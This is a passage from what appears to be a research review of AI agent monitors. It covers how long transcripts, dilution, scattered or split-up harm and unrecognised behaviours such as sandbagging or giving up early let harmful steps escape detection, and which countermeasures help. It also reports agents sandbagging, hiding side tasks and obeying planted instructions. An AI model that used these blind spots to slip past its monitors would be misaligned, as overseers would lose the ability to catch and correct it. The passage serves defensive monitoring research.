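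Misses of this kind follow a trend with position, as drift does, although they look like a burst in a single row of verdicts. The weak stretch is in the same part of every transcript of the same length, so the developer can map it in advance. The correction for drift, a curve of miss rate against step number, is not enough here, because step 300 might be in the middle of one transcript and at the end of another. The curve needs to account for the number of tokens both before and after the step.

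The pattern of misses also depends on what the monitor reads. If it judges each new action with the whole history as context, that action is always at the end of its input. Only the length of the history changes, so the miss rate should drift as the run gets longer, but there should be no weak middle. A monitor that reads a finished transcript once can miss more harmful steps in the middle. Under incremental monitoring, each harmful step starts at the end of the input and moves towards the middle as the agent continues, so the first check after the step is probably the most likely to catch it.

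The example may also exaggerate. If dilution causes most of the misses, ten harmful steps close together should be easier to notice than one, because they make up a larger share of the text around them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, copies of the unsafe passage kept detection fairly high even in the longest texts. The benefit would be smaller for a real plan, because its steps differ and some may look harmless alone. Spreading the steps out removes this benefit, and Martin and Roger suspect that harm spread over the whole transcript could be even harder to detect. A monitor may therefore miss a compact plan because all of it falls within a stretch where the monitor is weak, or miss a scattered plan because of dilution. Only a test that varies the spacing can show which problem is worse for a given monitor.

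### Monitors that hold up

Long transcripts harm some monitors more than others. Among the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested, WildGuard's detection fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard also had no marked weakness in the middle of the transcript at the lengths where most of the others did. Xu found that only two of seven models declined as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns. An average over models this different would not describe any one of them well, so developers have to test the monitor they intend to use.

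Not every model does worse with material in the middle of a long text. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how well models find facts in long documents, reports near-perfect extraction at every depth for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. ChatGPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was much weaker at drawing inferences from facts anywhere in the middle. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), researchers scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text. GPT-oss-120b behaved less safely in longer texts, but the position of the parts made little difference. Neither study tested a monitor, but they show that length and position can affect performance separately, so testing for one effect doesn't test for the other.

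One result seems to point in the opposite direction. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes a version of Kimi K2.6 whose visible reasoning sometimes left out a hidden side task, although researchers had not trained it to evade monitors. When this model completed such a task, its reasoning generally revealed the task more often in longer trajectories. The paper's explanation is that concealment becomes harder to sustain.

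This is compatible with Martin and Roger's finding because they kept the harm constant and added only harmless activity, while longer trajectories in the Kimi experiment also gave the model more opportunities to reveal itself. A monitor could therefore catch a larger share of long trajectories than of short ones, but miss a larger share of the harmful steps in them.

The Claude Code monitor's detection rate stayed flat over testers' sessions, which doesn't contradict the study either. The monitor isn't given the agent's prose or the tool results, which can make up much of a transcript, so its input grows more slowly than the session. That may be part of why the rate stayed flat, though Anthropic's test didn't isolate this effect.

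### Reviewing more actions at once

When a monitor must approve actions before they run, a developer may have it review several planned actions together to save calls. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, measured how this affects the monitor's verdicts. They built pairs of plans that differed only in the last action. One plan ended with a correct action and the other with a mistake that the software would have accepted, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer hadn't asked for or cancelling another customer's order. Six models judged each plan when shown its last one, two, three, five or eight actions.

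The design answers a question that natural transcripts can't, since long natural reviews also tend to contain different errors in different places. Here the error stays the same and only the amount reviewed changes. In the online shop that served as one of two test settings, the results for two of the models were:

| Actions reviewed together | Llama 3.3 70B: bad plans caught | Llama 3.3 70B: clean plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans caught | Claude Opus 4.8: clean plans rejected |
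|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 98.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 100% | 32% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 100% | 74% |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Both models caught more bad plans in longer reviews, but they also ended up rejecting nearly every plan. For all six models in both settings, the share of bad plans caught minus the share of clean plans rejected was highest when they reviewed one or two actions. The shop had only 31 clean plans, so its false rejection rates are rough. The other setting, a simulated collection of apps called AppWorld, had 200. Opus 4.8 rejected 31% of those when it reviewed one action and 70% when it reviewed eight.

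The main cause was missing information. Actions that haven't run yet have no results, so the monitor can't check the eighth action against what the first seven would return. When the researchers supplied those results from a recording, Llama's false rejections at eight actions fell from 94% to 29%. When they added meaningless text of a similar length instead, the rate was 97%. The longer reviews in this experiment even contained fewer tokens, because they replaced records of executed actions with short descriptions of planned ones.

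This problem is different from the one Martin and Roger found, and it has the opposite effect on verdicts. Monitors rejected more when they were shown a handful of actions without results, but missed more when the transcript included hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Han and colleagues tested newer models than Martin and Roger did, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but reviews of eight actions can't show whether those models still miss more harm in very long transcripts.

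Han and colleagues also moved the error to earlier places in the review. When the review covered eight actions, Qwen2.5 14B, the smallest model, stopped all errors in the last place but only 24% of those in the fourth. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 97% and 88%. Han and colleagues call this an interior blind spot. But the monitor's verdict was the longest opening part of the plan that it judged safe, so it could approve the first few actions and still stop the last one. A monitor that became more likely to stop an action as unexecuted actions accumulated would produce the same pattern even if it checked the middle just as carefully, so the finding is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it first appears.

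### Whether a second look catches what the first one missed

Incremental monitoring is the obvious response to weaker detection in the middle of a transcript, since it lets the monitor read each action while it is still recent. Martin and Roger cut the transcript off after successive actions and gave the monitor everything up to each cut. They also tried using only some of the cuts to save calls. Detection improved as the monitor ran more often.

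To know how much protection extra looks add, one has to compare the result with independence. If one look detects the harm with probability d and the looks are independent, at least one of k looks detects it with probability

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

With d at 5%, ten independent looks would detect the harm 40% of the time and fifty looks 92% of the time. But the formula assumes that every look is equally likely to detect the harm, which is wrong for incremental monitoring if detection depends on how recent the action is. The correct comparison multiplies the separate miss rates and subtracts the product from 1, giving 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₖ).

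Suppose the first look after a harmful action detects it 60% of the time, and each of nine later looks detects it 5% of the time. If the ten looks are independent, together they catch 75% of such actions. If the later looks catch only what the first one already caught, the total stays at 60%. A developer can see where a monitor falls between these values by recording the verdict of every look, instead of only whether any look raised a flag. More frequent looks can also improve detection because the first look comes sooner after the harmful action, so an improvement alone doesn't show that the later looks catch actions the first one missed.

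The experiment by Han and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison. Each model judged the same bad plan five times, with a different number of actions in view, and the published averages include the share of plans that at least three of the five verdicts rejected. The remaining plans are those that the monitor missed three times or more. Independent verdicts with the same five miss rates would have produced far fewer of them:

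| Monitor and setting | Missed at least three times in five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, shop | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, shop | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AppWorld | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AppWorld | 7.4% | 0.7% |

For Llama in the shop, that is 23 plans out of 200, compared with the three expected if looks at the same harm were independent. The plans share only 31 starting situations, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a difference this large in both settings is hard to attribute to chance. The looks are clearly not independent, probably because some errors are harder to see than others, whatever surrounds them.

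Few results come closer than this one to direct evidence that a monitor's misses depend on each other. However, all five reviews judged the same harmful action, so the result applies to repeated reviews of one action, not to successive steps. The reviews also differed in how much they showed the monitor, which probably made them agree less than five identical reviews would. None of Llama's 200 bad plans in the shop passed all five reviews, but the eight-action review also rejected nearly every clean plan, so this isn't evidence that combining reviews works.

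False alarms were also correlated across reviews. In AppWorld, 22% of clean plans passed all five of Opus 4.8's reviews, compared with the 0.9% expected if the reviews were independent. This correlation helps incremental monitoring because false alarms add up more slowly over many reviews. Extra reviews are therefore likely to add both less detection and fewer false alarms than independence would predict, and a developer should measure both on whole transcripts.

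The models could usually identify an obvious harmful command when the transcript ended right after it. Martin and Roger also tried to get this benefit of recency in a single pass by inserting, after every tool call, a reminder to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped the monitors catch the obvious commands, but not the subtle firewall cases with 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. One simple explanation is that a reminder restores the monitor's attention to a command that is suspicious on sight, but can't supply the context that makes a subtle one suspicious.

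Training also helped more with obvious commands than with the firewall cases. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on genuine transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with one-line harmful commands inserted. The model became much better at finding such commands, but its improvement on the firewall cases with padding in front was not statistically significant. Training on a substitute task, finding violations of a spending policy in long artificial logs, helped slightly with the obvious commands and made the model worse on the firewall cases. A monitor that performs well on planted one-line commands may therefore still miss subtle harm in transcripts of the same length, so a test for position effects needs both kinds of harm.

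## Misses caused by the kind of behaviour or by missing information

A monitor that misses a harmful step because of its position in the transcript may still catch a later one in a better position. When the cause is the kind of behaviour, later steps of the same kind are no easier to catch. A monitor that doesn't classify invented test results as harmful is as likely to miss the tenth as the first. A monitor may also classify a behaviour as harmful but lack the information to detect it. If an agent writes "the user approved this by phone" before every payment, a monitor without phone records can't check the claim for any of them.

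Both causes create a shared blind spot, but they need different fixes. A monitor can learn to recognise a type of behaviour through instructions or training. If it can't judge the behaviour from its input, it needs more information, because reading the same transcript more carefully won't help.

### Two types of behaviour that a monitor never flagged

A small 2026 experiment may illustrate the first cause. It studied sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, using transcripts from MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research problems. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled MALT to test its own monitors. In most of the transcripts used, METR had instructed the agent to sandbag.

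The researchers used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens each, of which 293 were harmless. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript for deception twice, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages, with the highest chunk score used for the transcript. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and the threshold for a flag was 50.

| Behaviour | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunking caught |
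|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | About 93% |
| Imitating a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refusing the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | A small share |
| Unneeded reasoning about the kind of task | None (both monitors missed all 53) |
| Giving up early | None (both monitors missed all 17) |

Chunking lost only one of the whole-transcript monitor's detections and raised no false alarms. It worked on the first two behaviours, which suggests that harmless text around the evidence caused many of the misses there. Length and position can't easily explain the last two rows, because short chunks should have reduced those problems too. Both monitors gave these 70 transcripts scores near zero, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have caught them either. The simplest explanation is that this monitor doesn't recognise the two behaviours at all.

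The two groups make up 27% of the 260 sandbagging transcripts. A monitor that always missed these behaviours would miss any plan made up only of them, no matter how many steps the plan had.

One weakness of the inference is that it depends on how many chunks contained evidence. If each of the 53 transcripts had five chunks, the monitor read 265 chunks without flagging any. If every chunk contained evidence and had an independent 5% chance of being caught, the monitor would miss them all about once in a million experiments. But if only one chunk per transcript contained evidence, the monitor had just 53 chances to catch it, and would miss them all 7% of the time. An agent also gives up only once, usually at the end. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can miss the same behaviour in many transcripts, but it doesn't show several misses in a row within one transcript.

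Some of the labels are also disputable. METR itself calls reasoning about the task "potentially benign". In one example, an agent asked itself whether its task concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI research, then began looking for the answer. If that reasoning is harmless, the monitor was right not to flag it.

The experiment also used only one small model, one set of instructions and one chunk size. METR's best monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 78% of sandbagging at a 5% false alarm rate. That figure pools all types of sandbagging, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 recognised the two types that GPT-4.1 mini missed. METR also found that monitors detected less sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, probably because some behaviours are visible only there. A monitor without access to the reasoning would miss those behaviours because it lacks information.

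This is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 mini had a blind spot for at least one type of behaviour, but weak evidence about stronger monitors. A useful follow-up would give several models the same 70 transcripts, with the reasoning visible and a plain description of the behaviour to look for.

Training a monitor to catch one type of misbehaviour can make it miss more of another. *AutoMonitor-Bench* trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the scoring rose from 49% to 86%. A developer who tested only on insecure code would have found no misses. When the model was trained on every category together, its miss rate on loophole exploitation still rose, to 70%.

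### When the transcript cannot settle the question

A monitor may also lack the information needed to identify when an agent gives up too early. In one MALT example, an agent quit after using half of its token allowance. METR could call this premature because other models and humans had completed the task, but the transcript alone doesn't show that they had.

Xu calculated the best result that any monitor could achieve with a given input. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor blocks and the share of harmless ones that it approves. Guessing scores 50%. For Xu's main test, in which a service may leak one customer's data to another, the definition can be rearranged:

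balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (leaks blocked − clean transcripts blocked) / 2

Here both terms in brackets are shares between 0 and 1. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that their difference can reach under any rule for deciding what to block. It is 0 if leaking and clean transcripts have exactly the same distribution, and 1 if a perfect rule could separate them. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

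Suppose a customer asks for their delivery address. In 40% of leaks the service answers with something that can't be an address, such as a blood group. In the other 60% it gives another customer's address, which looks just like a correct answer. The best rule is to block every answer that isn't an address. This catches 40% of leaks without false alarms, so TV is 0.4 and the highest possible balanced accuracy is 70%. No monitor can catch more leaks without also blocking clean transcripts, and at a 1% false alarm rate any monitor would still miss at least 59% of leaks.

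An ideal monitor's chance of missing all ten leaks depends on whether each leak provides new evidence. If each leak has its own 40% chance of showing an obviously wrong value, the monitor misses all ten 0.6% of the time. If the service repeats the same value ten times, the monitor misses all ten 60% of the time. The miss rate per leak is 60% in both cases, but in the second case all ten leaks share a blind spot.

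Xu's longer sessions resemble the second case because the other turns provide no further evidence about the leak. Monitors reading a single session scored between 49.6% and 50.3% as session length grew from 2 to 64 turns.

### Evidence that the monitor does not use

A monitor can also fail when its input does contain the answer. Xu therefore divides the distance between a monitor's balanced accuracy and 100% into three parts. The first is the loss that no monitor could avoid with that input. The second comes from missing background knowledge, and the third from evidence that the monitor could have used but didn't. Three versions of the leak test separate them, with the average loss in percentage points:

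| What the leaked value looks like | Unavoidable | Missing knowledge | Unused evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly like the customer's own data | 50 | 0 | About 0 |
| A valid value that only the test's designer knows is wrong | 0 | 50 | About 0 |
| The wrong kind of value, such as a blood group for an address | 0 | 0 | 39 |

The last row is surprising because a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field scores 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. That average means the models blocked leaks only about 22 percentage points more often than they blocked clean sessions. More capable models weren't clearly better, though nine models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

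Much of this loss disappeared when Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. The average score of the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of their gap to a perfect score. The instruction made no difference when leaks looked exactly like clean answers, as the bound requires. The models evidently could recognise a wrong value but often didn't check for one unless told to. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16 points.

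To catch leaks that one session can't reveal, models need both new information and a rule for using it. With a second execution, the models scored 90.0% with the comparison rule and 65.8% without it. Six models that received the customer's correct value scored 68.2% without a rule and 100% with one. Imagining a second execution hadn't helped because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the four possible values. The models usually repeated the value they had already seen.

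A developer can use the same design to find the cause of a blind spot. If a better rule alone improves detection, the monitor wasn't using evidence it already had. If detection improves only after the monitor receives new data, its original input lacked necessary information.

The miss rate alone doesn't show whether a monitor had the information it needed to detect a leak. When Xu offered "cannot verify" as a third answer on undecidable cases, the models chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean sessions. Because leaks and clean sessions looked the same, Sonnet 4 must have blocked about the same share of leaks, so its miss rate would look low even though it couldn't tell the two apart.

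Long sessions can cancel the gain from a second execution and the comparison rule. With both in place, two of seven monitors lost up to 39 points of balanced accuracy in Xu's longer sessions, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Results from short sessions did not show which monitors would decline. These monitors had the information they needed, so the decline is an effect of session length, separate from the blind spot.

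Xu's long sessions are synthetic, and the models include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current models. Today's monitors may use obvious evidence much better than 60.9% suggests. The bound still applies to them because it depends only on the input.

### Rules that a model reads but does not apply

A monitor can miss violations even when its instructions include the rules. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with simple programs that check an agent's tool calls and logs for forbidden actions. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of the grading program, so it had access to the rules. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the programs found. They included irreversible actions taken without the user's confirmation and unauthorised transactions.

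Ye and colleagues then also gave the judge the complete server logs, and it missed the same 12 violations. If every violation had been equally hard to catch and the second set of 12 misses had been random, the chance of an exact match would have been about 1 in 17 million, so the misses depended on the violations themselves. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which system had flagged what, examined the 12 cases, and the final human verdict agreed with the programs every time. In a larger comparison covering 14 agent models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations, or 39%.

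This is better evidence of a lasting blind spot than a single miss rate, because the misses persisted when the input changed. But it comes from repeated judgments of the same violations, so it doesn't show that several violations in one trajectory would all be missed. The comparison also favours the programs, since it includes only the 27 violations they found, and it can't show how many violations no rule covered.

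When a developer can write a rule as a program, running the program is safer than asking a model to apply the rule. But a precise rule also limits what the monitor looks at. In one of Xu's experiments, responses contained a second detail that could leak, besides the field the customer had asked for. Monitors that compared only the requested field across two executions caught 99.7% of leaks in that field, but only 1.4% of leaks in the second detail. Monitors that looked for any difference between the executions caught 90.4% of leaks in the second detail, but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, mostly because the service had worded its answer differently. A narrow check can therefore make an unreliable monitor very good at catching the leaks it checks for, while it still misses leaks just outside the check.

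### A flaw that two AI judges approved

AI judges can also overlook a fault in the test itself. The first version of Xu's leak test used hand-written pairs of values for 40 situations. Each pair contained the customer's own value and another customer's value, and a reader who saw only one was not supposed to be able to tell which it was. Two leading language models checked the pairs independently and approved all 40.

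Xu then found that the other customer's value was larger, later or higher-ranked in 25 of the 28 pairs with a natural order. If the order were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 36,000 tests. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, even if it could not recognise leaks.

Xu fixed the test by assigning the two roles with a virtual coin toss, and three earlier findings no longer held. For example, models that received the correct value but no rule scored 90% before the fix and 68.2% after it, when size no longer revealed the answer.

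Both judges missed the flaw, plausibly because no single pair looks wrong and the pattern appears only when counting across all the pairs. A second judge that checks pairs the same way adds little protection against such a flaw. A hidden clue of this type can also make a blind spot look smaller than it is, so a developer should check test data for simple statistical patterns before relying on a monitor's score.

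### Harm split into innocent-looking parts

Some harmful tasks consist of requests that each look harmless alone. A monitor that reads one request at a time has almost no useful evidence at any step, so it will miss every step of the plan. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) studied this problem with 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud and harassment. The best monitors were up to 86% accurate at judging whether the overall intention was malicious, but accuracy fell sharply when unrelated harmless work was mixed in. Using more capable models, making basic changes to the instructions or combining several models didn't reliably help.

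Later results are more encouraging. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Some contained split-up harm. In others, something the agent read, such as an email, contained a planted instruction. These are results for three monitors based on the same model, Gemma 4, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts:

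| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up harm caught | Split-up harm first flagged at the right time | Obeyed planted instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message, judging the action in it | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| Whole history, judging the purpose of the tasks together | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the false alarm limit |
| Whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |

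The history supplies much of the information that single messages lack. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 86% from 2025, because the tests and measures differ, but they show that a monitor can detect harm split across messages.

The last column shows how much the monitor's question matters. The second and third monitors use the same model and read the same history, but they are asked different questions. In this part of the test, both the harmful and the harmless transcripts contain a planted instruction, and only in the harmful ones does the agent obey it. A monitor that judges the purpose of the tasks reacts to the instruction in both, and no threshold brought its false alarm rate below 63%. If its threshold were strict enough to keep false alarms at a usable level, it would miss most of these attacks throughout the trajectory. Asking about the agent's action lets the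 monitor tell the two kinds of transcript apart without any new information, much like naming the check in Xu's test.

Timing is still poor. The right time to flag runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. Even the best configuration raised its first flag in that window in only half of the transcripts where the harm was split up. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps, so the monitors detected something but failed to identify when it became harmful. Early flags are less dangerous than misses, but they would interrupt agents that might still have refused.

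The test may itself contain hidden patterns, because one model wrote every agent message and tool result. Pramod and colleagues checked the main results with monitors based on other models, but on the same transcripts. They also plan to release the score a monitor gave each message it judged. Combined with labels for each harmful action, those scores would show whether a monitor that underrates one action also underrates the next. The share of transcripts caught and the time of the first flag can't show this.

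## Changing how the monitor looks so that misses do not line up

A change to a monitor breaks up a cluster of misses only if it changes what caused them. Rereading a passage in a fresh session can help if the monitor's own earlier verdicts caused the misses, but probably won't if a remark in the passage caused them. Neither a fresh session nor a later review will help if the monitor doesn't classify the behaviour as harmful. Running the monitor several times on the same transcript helps distinguish these causes, so developers should do that before paying for more monitoring.

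### Giving neighbouring steps to different readings

Interleaving protects a message by keeping a burst of errors from destroying every copy of a digit. A developer can similarly have two sessions of the same monitor take turns giving verdicts, with both reading every step for context. If one session enters a run of misses, the other still judges every second step.

With the invented burst values used earlier, the escape rates for ten consecutive harmful steps are:

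| Arrangement | Bad stretches come from the session | Bad stretches come from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| One session judges each step once | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Two sessions judge alternate steps | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| One session judges the ten steps again 20 steps later | 0.17% | 1.2% |
| Two sessions both judge every step | 0.12% | 1.2% |

Alternating between the two sessions requires more reading but no more verdicts, and it cuts the escape rate about eightfold if their bad stretches are independent. Judging every step twice helps even when the transcript causes the bad stretches, because the modeled monitor still catches 10% of harmful steps in a bad stretch and gets a second chance at each one. A second judgment would not help a real monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

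A second reading also works better after a delay. If it started at once, the session would usually still be in the bad stretch, and the monitor would miss 0.5% of plans instead of 0.17%. But a delayed reading may come after the harm is done.

If a monitor reads the run in chunks, the developer can move the chunk boundaries. Chunks of four steps separate the backup agent's search for a password (step 4) from its use of that password (step 6). A second set of chunks that starts two steps later puts both in steps 3–6. If each chunk starts half a chunk after the one before, any two steps up to half a chunk apart appear together at least once. *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026), which looks for anomalies in network traffic, uses half-overlapping windows because separate ones can split a short event and weaken its signal. Overlap can't bring together steps that are a full chunk or more apart, so the copying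 of the customer table at step 7 and its upload at step 11 never share a chunk of four.

Extra looks give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that ten independent looks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm 40.1% of the time. If the looks depend on each other, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

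A developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but the monitor may then miss most of the harmful behavior it would otherwise catch. Gao tested a monitor that reads an agent's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes while it works. The agent made ten attempts at each task. The monitor had a 92% chance of scoring a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks that included a harmful attempt.

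### Adding up weak evidence

Many monitors produce a suspicion score and turn it into a flag only when it passes a threshold. Ten scores just below the threshold then count as ten misses, even if harmless work would almost never produce ten such scores in a row. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, makes use of them. *SafeDream* (2026), which detects attempts to lead a chatbot into harmful answers over several turns, applies it to risk scores in this form:

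total = max(0, previous total + score − baseline)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed level. *SafeDream* first converts each score to log-odds, but plain points show the idea just as well. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10, the baseline is 2 and the alarm level is 7:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
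| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The alarm comes at step 8, although no single score is above 5. The low score at step 7 takes one point off the total without erasing the earlier evidence. The total can't go below zero, so a long harmless stretch doesn't create a negative total that later harmful steps would first have to offset.

The choice of baseline matters more in long runs. *SafeDream* uses the average for harmless conversations. Over thousands of steps, a total computed with that baseline would drift upward by chance, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A baseline between the harmless average and the average expected for harm avoids this drift.

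CUSUM helps with a burst only if the monitor's scores during the burst are still somewhat higher than normal. GPT-4.1 mini gave scores near zero to the 70 sandbagging transcripts that it missed whether it read them whole or in chunks, so CUSUM would have had nothing to add up.

Where weak evidence does exist, accumulating it can speed up detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looked for where a language model's answer starts to contain invented content. At the same false alarm rate, a trained version of CUSUM needed 11–13 tokens to detect this, compared with 31 for a method that scored each token separately. The CUSUM figure is an average over only the cases it caught, so it doesn't show whether CUSUM also caught more cases than the other method.

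### What clustered false alarms cost

CUSUM responds to suspicious steps that come close together, so it also responds when the monitor wrongly flags several harmless steps close together. In a simple version, each flag adds 1 to a running total, each unflagged step subtracts 1, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 3. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of harmless steps and those flags are independent, a harmless run lasts 1,020 steps on average before the alarm goes off.

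If the monitor still flags 10% of harmless steps overall, but the chance of a false flag is 50% right after another false flag and 5.6% otherwise, the average number of steps before a false alarm falls to 77. To get back to about 1,000, the developer has to raise the alarm level from 3 to 7, which slows detection. If the monitor flags each harmful step independently with a 74% chance, the alarm takes an average of 5.2 consecutive harmful steps to go off at level 3 and 13.5 at level 7, so a ten-step plan would often finish before the higher level is reached.

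These figures are calculated from invented rates, and a limited search found no measurement of this effect for a real agent monitor. The dependence is a recognised problem, though. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each output depends on earlier ones, rather than treating outputs as independent draws.

A likelihood ratio can account for the dependence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method called E-valuator, which divides the probability of seeing all the scores so far in a failing run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one. Raising an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%, keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α over a run of any length, provided the probabilities are correct.

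With the rates above, a first flag is 0.74/0.10 = 7.4 times as likely on a harmful step as on a harmless one. If false flags are independent, two flags in a row give a ratio of 7.4² = 55, which is enough for an alarm. With clustering, each further flag in a row multiplies the ratio by only 0.74/0.50 = 1.48. The ratio is then 11 after two flags, 16 after three and 24 after four, so an alarm takes four flags. A developer who ignored the clustering would raise the alarm after two and lose the guarantee.

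Dubey's simpler solution is to set the CUSUM alarm level from whole harmless runs. The developer records the highest total that each run reached and chooses a level that only, say, 5% of the runs exceeded. Those totals already include the effect of any clustering of false alarms. However, the level applies only to the conditions under which the runs were recorded. When Dubey used a detector calibrated on one agent model to watch another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance.

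### How much time a detector needs

Dubey's study also shows when accumulation is worthwhile. It compared two detectors that were trained only on healthy runs and do not call a language model. One uses a small recurrent network to predict the next step's measurements, such as the content of the text and the type of action, and adds up its prediction errors with CUSUM. The other has no memory and measures how far each step is from normal.

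On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent trajectories from another research group, detection depended on how many steps remained after the failure began. Only 53 of the 771 failures had at least nine steps left. The accumulating detector caught 50.9% of these (about 27), and the memoryless one caught 17.0% (about 9). Neither caught any of the failures with three or fewer steps left, which made up 61% of the total. Across all 771 failures, the accumulating detector caught just 4.8% at a false alarm budget of 5%.

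Dubey's own 1,002 episodes with planted failures show the same trend. The accumulating detector's lead was 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained, 14 points with four to eight steps and 40 points with nine or more. These were task failures, such as loops and corrupted data, so the exact figures won't apply to deliberate harm. But a detector that has to build up evidence will always be weak against short plans, so a single very suspicious step should also be enough to raise the alarm.

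### Carrying facts forward in a ledger

Adding up scores discards the reasons for them. A monitor can instead write down relevant facts and judge those. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this on an agent that reads a user's email, works out how much money she owes her friends and pays them. They extended the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens with extra email and file searches, and planted one of four violations near the beginning, middle or end:

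- a payment to an address that differs from the right one by a letter;
- a payment to a person who doesn't hold the role the user named;
- a large forbidden payment split into three smaller ones;
- a payment from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

Each violating transcript had a harmless counterpart, and there were 20 trajectories for every combination of length and position. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the average score of violating transcripts minus the average score of harmless ones.

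The ordinary monitor read the whole transcript and gave it one score. Beyond 30,000 tokens, such monitors could rate harmless transcripts as more suspicious than violating ones, and for Sonnet 4.5 the gap between the two groups' scores was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. At that point no threshold helps much, because one strict enough to keep false alarms rare would miss nearly all the violations.

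The ledger method splits the work between two model calls. The first reads the whole transcript and extracts specific facts into a ledger, such as the recipient the user named and the recipient the agent paid. The second scores the transcript using only the ledger. With this method, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap above 1.5 for most violations at the longest length, and all seven models improved on the ruled-out budget category. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations.

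The ledger also reduced refusals. Haiku 4.5 had refused to judge 80–100% of the split-payment transcripts, apparently because it took the question as a request for help with money laundering. A neutral request to list repeated payments avoided this, but the list was sometimes so neutral that the second call didn't flag it as suspicious.

It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the ledger itself. Each violation had its own extraction prompt that named the thing to check, and three of the four also required a pass or fail verdict. The ordinary monitor didn't get this hint. It was also told that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, which could excuse some of the planted payments. Xu found that naming the check is enough to produce large gains, so a fair test would give the same hint to a monitor without a ledger. A developer also wouldn't know in advance which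 prompt a real transcript needs.

The first call builds the ledger in a single pass over the finished transcript, so it can still overlook a fact in the middle, and the second call cannot recover it. Extract-and-evaluate monitoring, which *Back to Basics* (2026) builds on, has the same weakness because one monitor picks out the suspicious steps of a trajectory in order and another judges only those. Both methods can bring distant steps together, but they add an extraction step in which a single miss can hide several harmful steps at once.

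### Keeping a memory of the task at every step

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, developed a monitor called RGE that updates its memory as the agent works. Before the agent starts, a language model lists what the task requires and what evidence would show that each requirement has been met. After each step, one model call describes the step in fixed fields, such as its purpose, its relation to the task and the evidence behind it. Ordinary code does the rest. It marks a requirement as met only if the step satisfies set criteria, and then calculates three deviations between 0 and 1:

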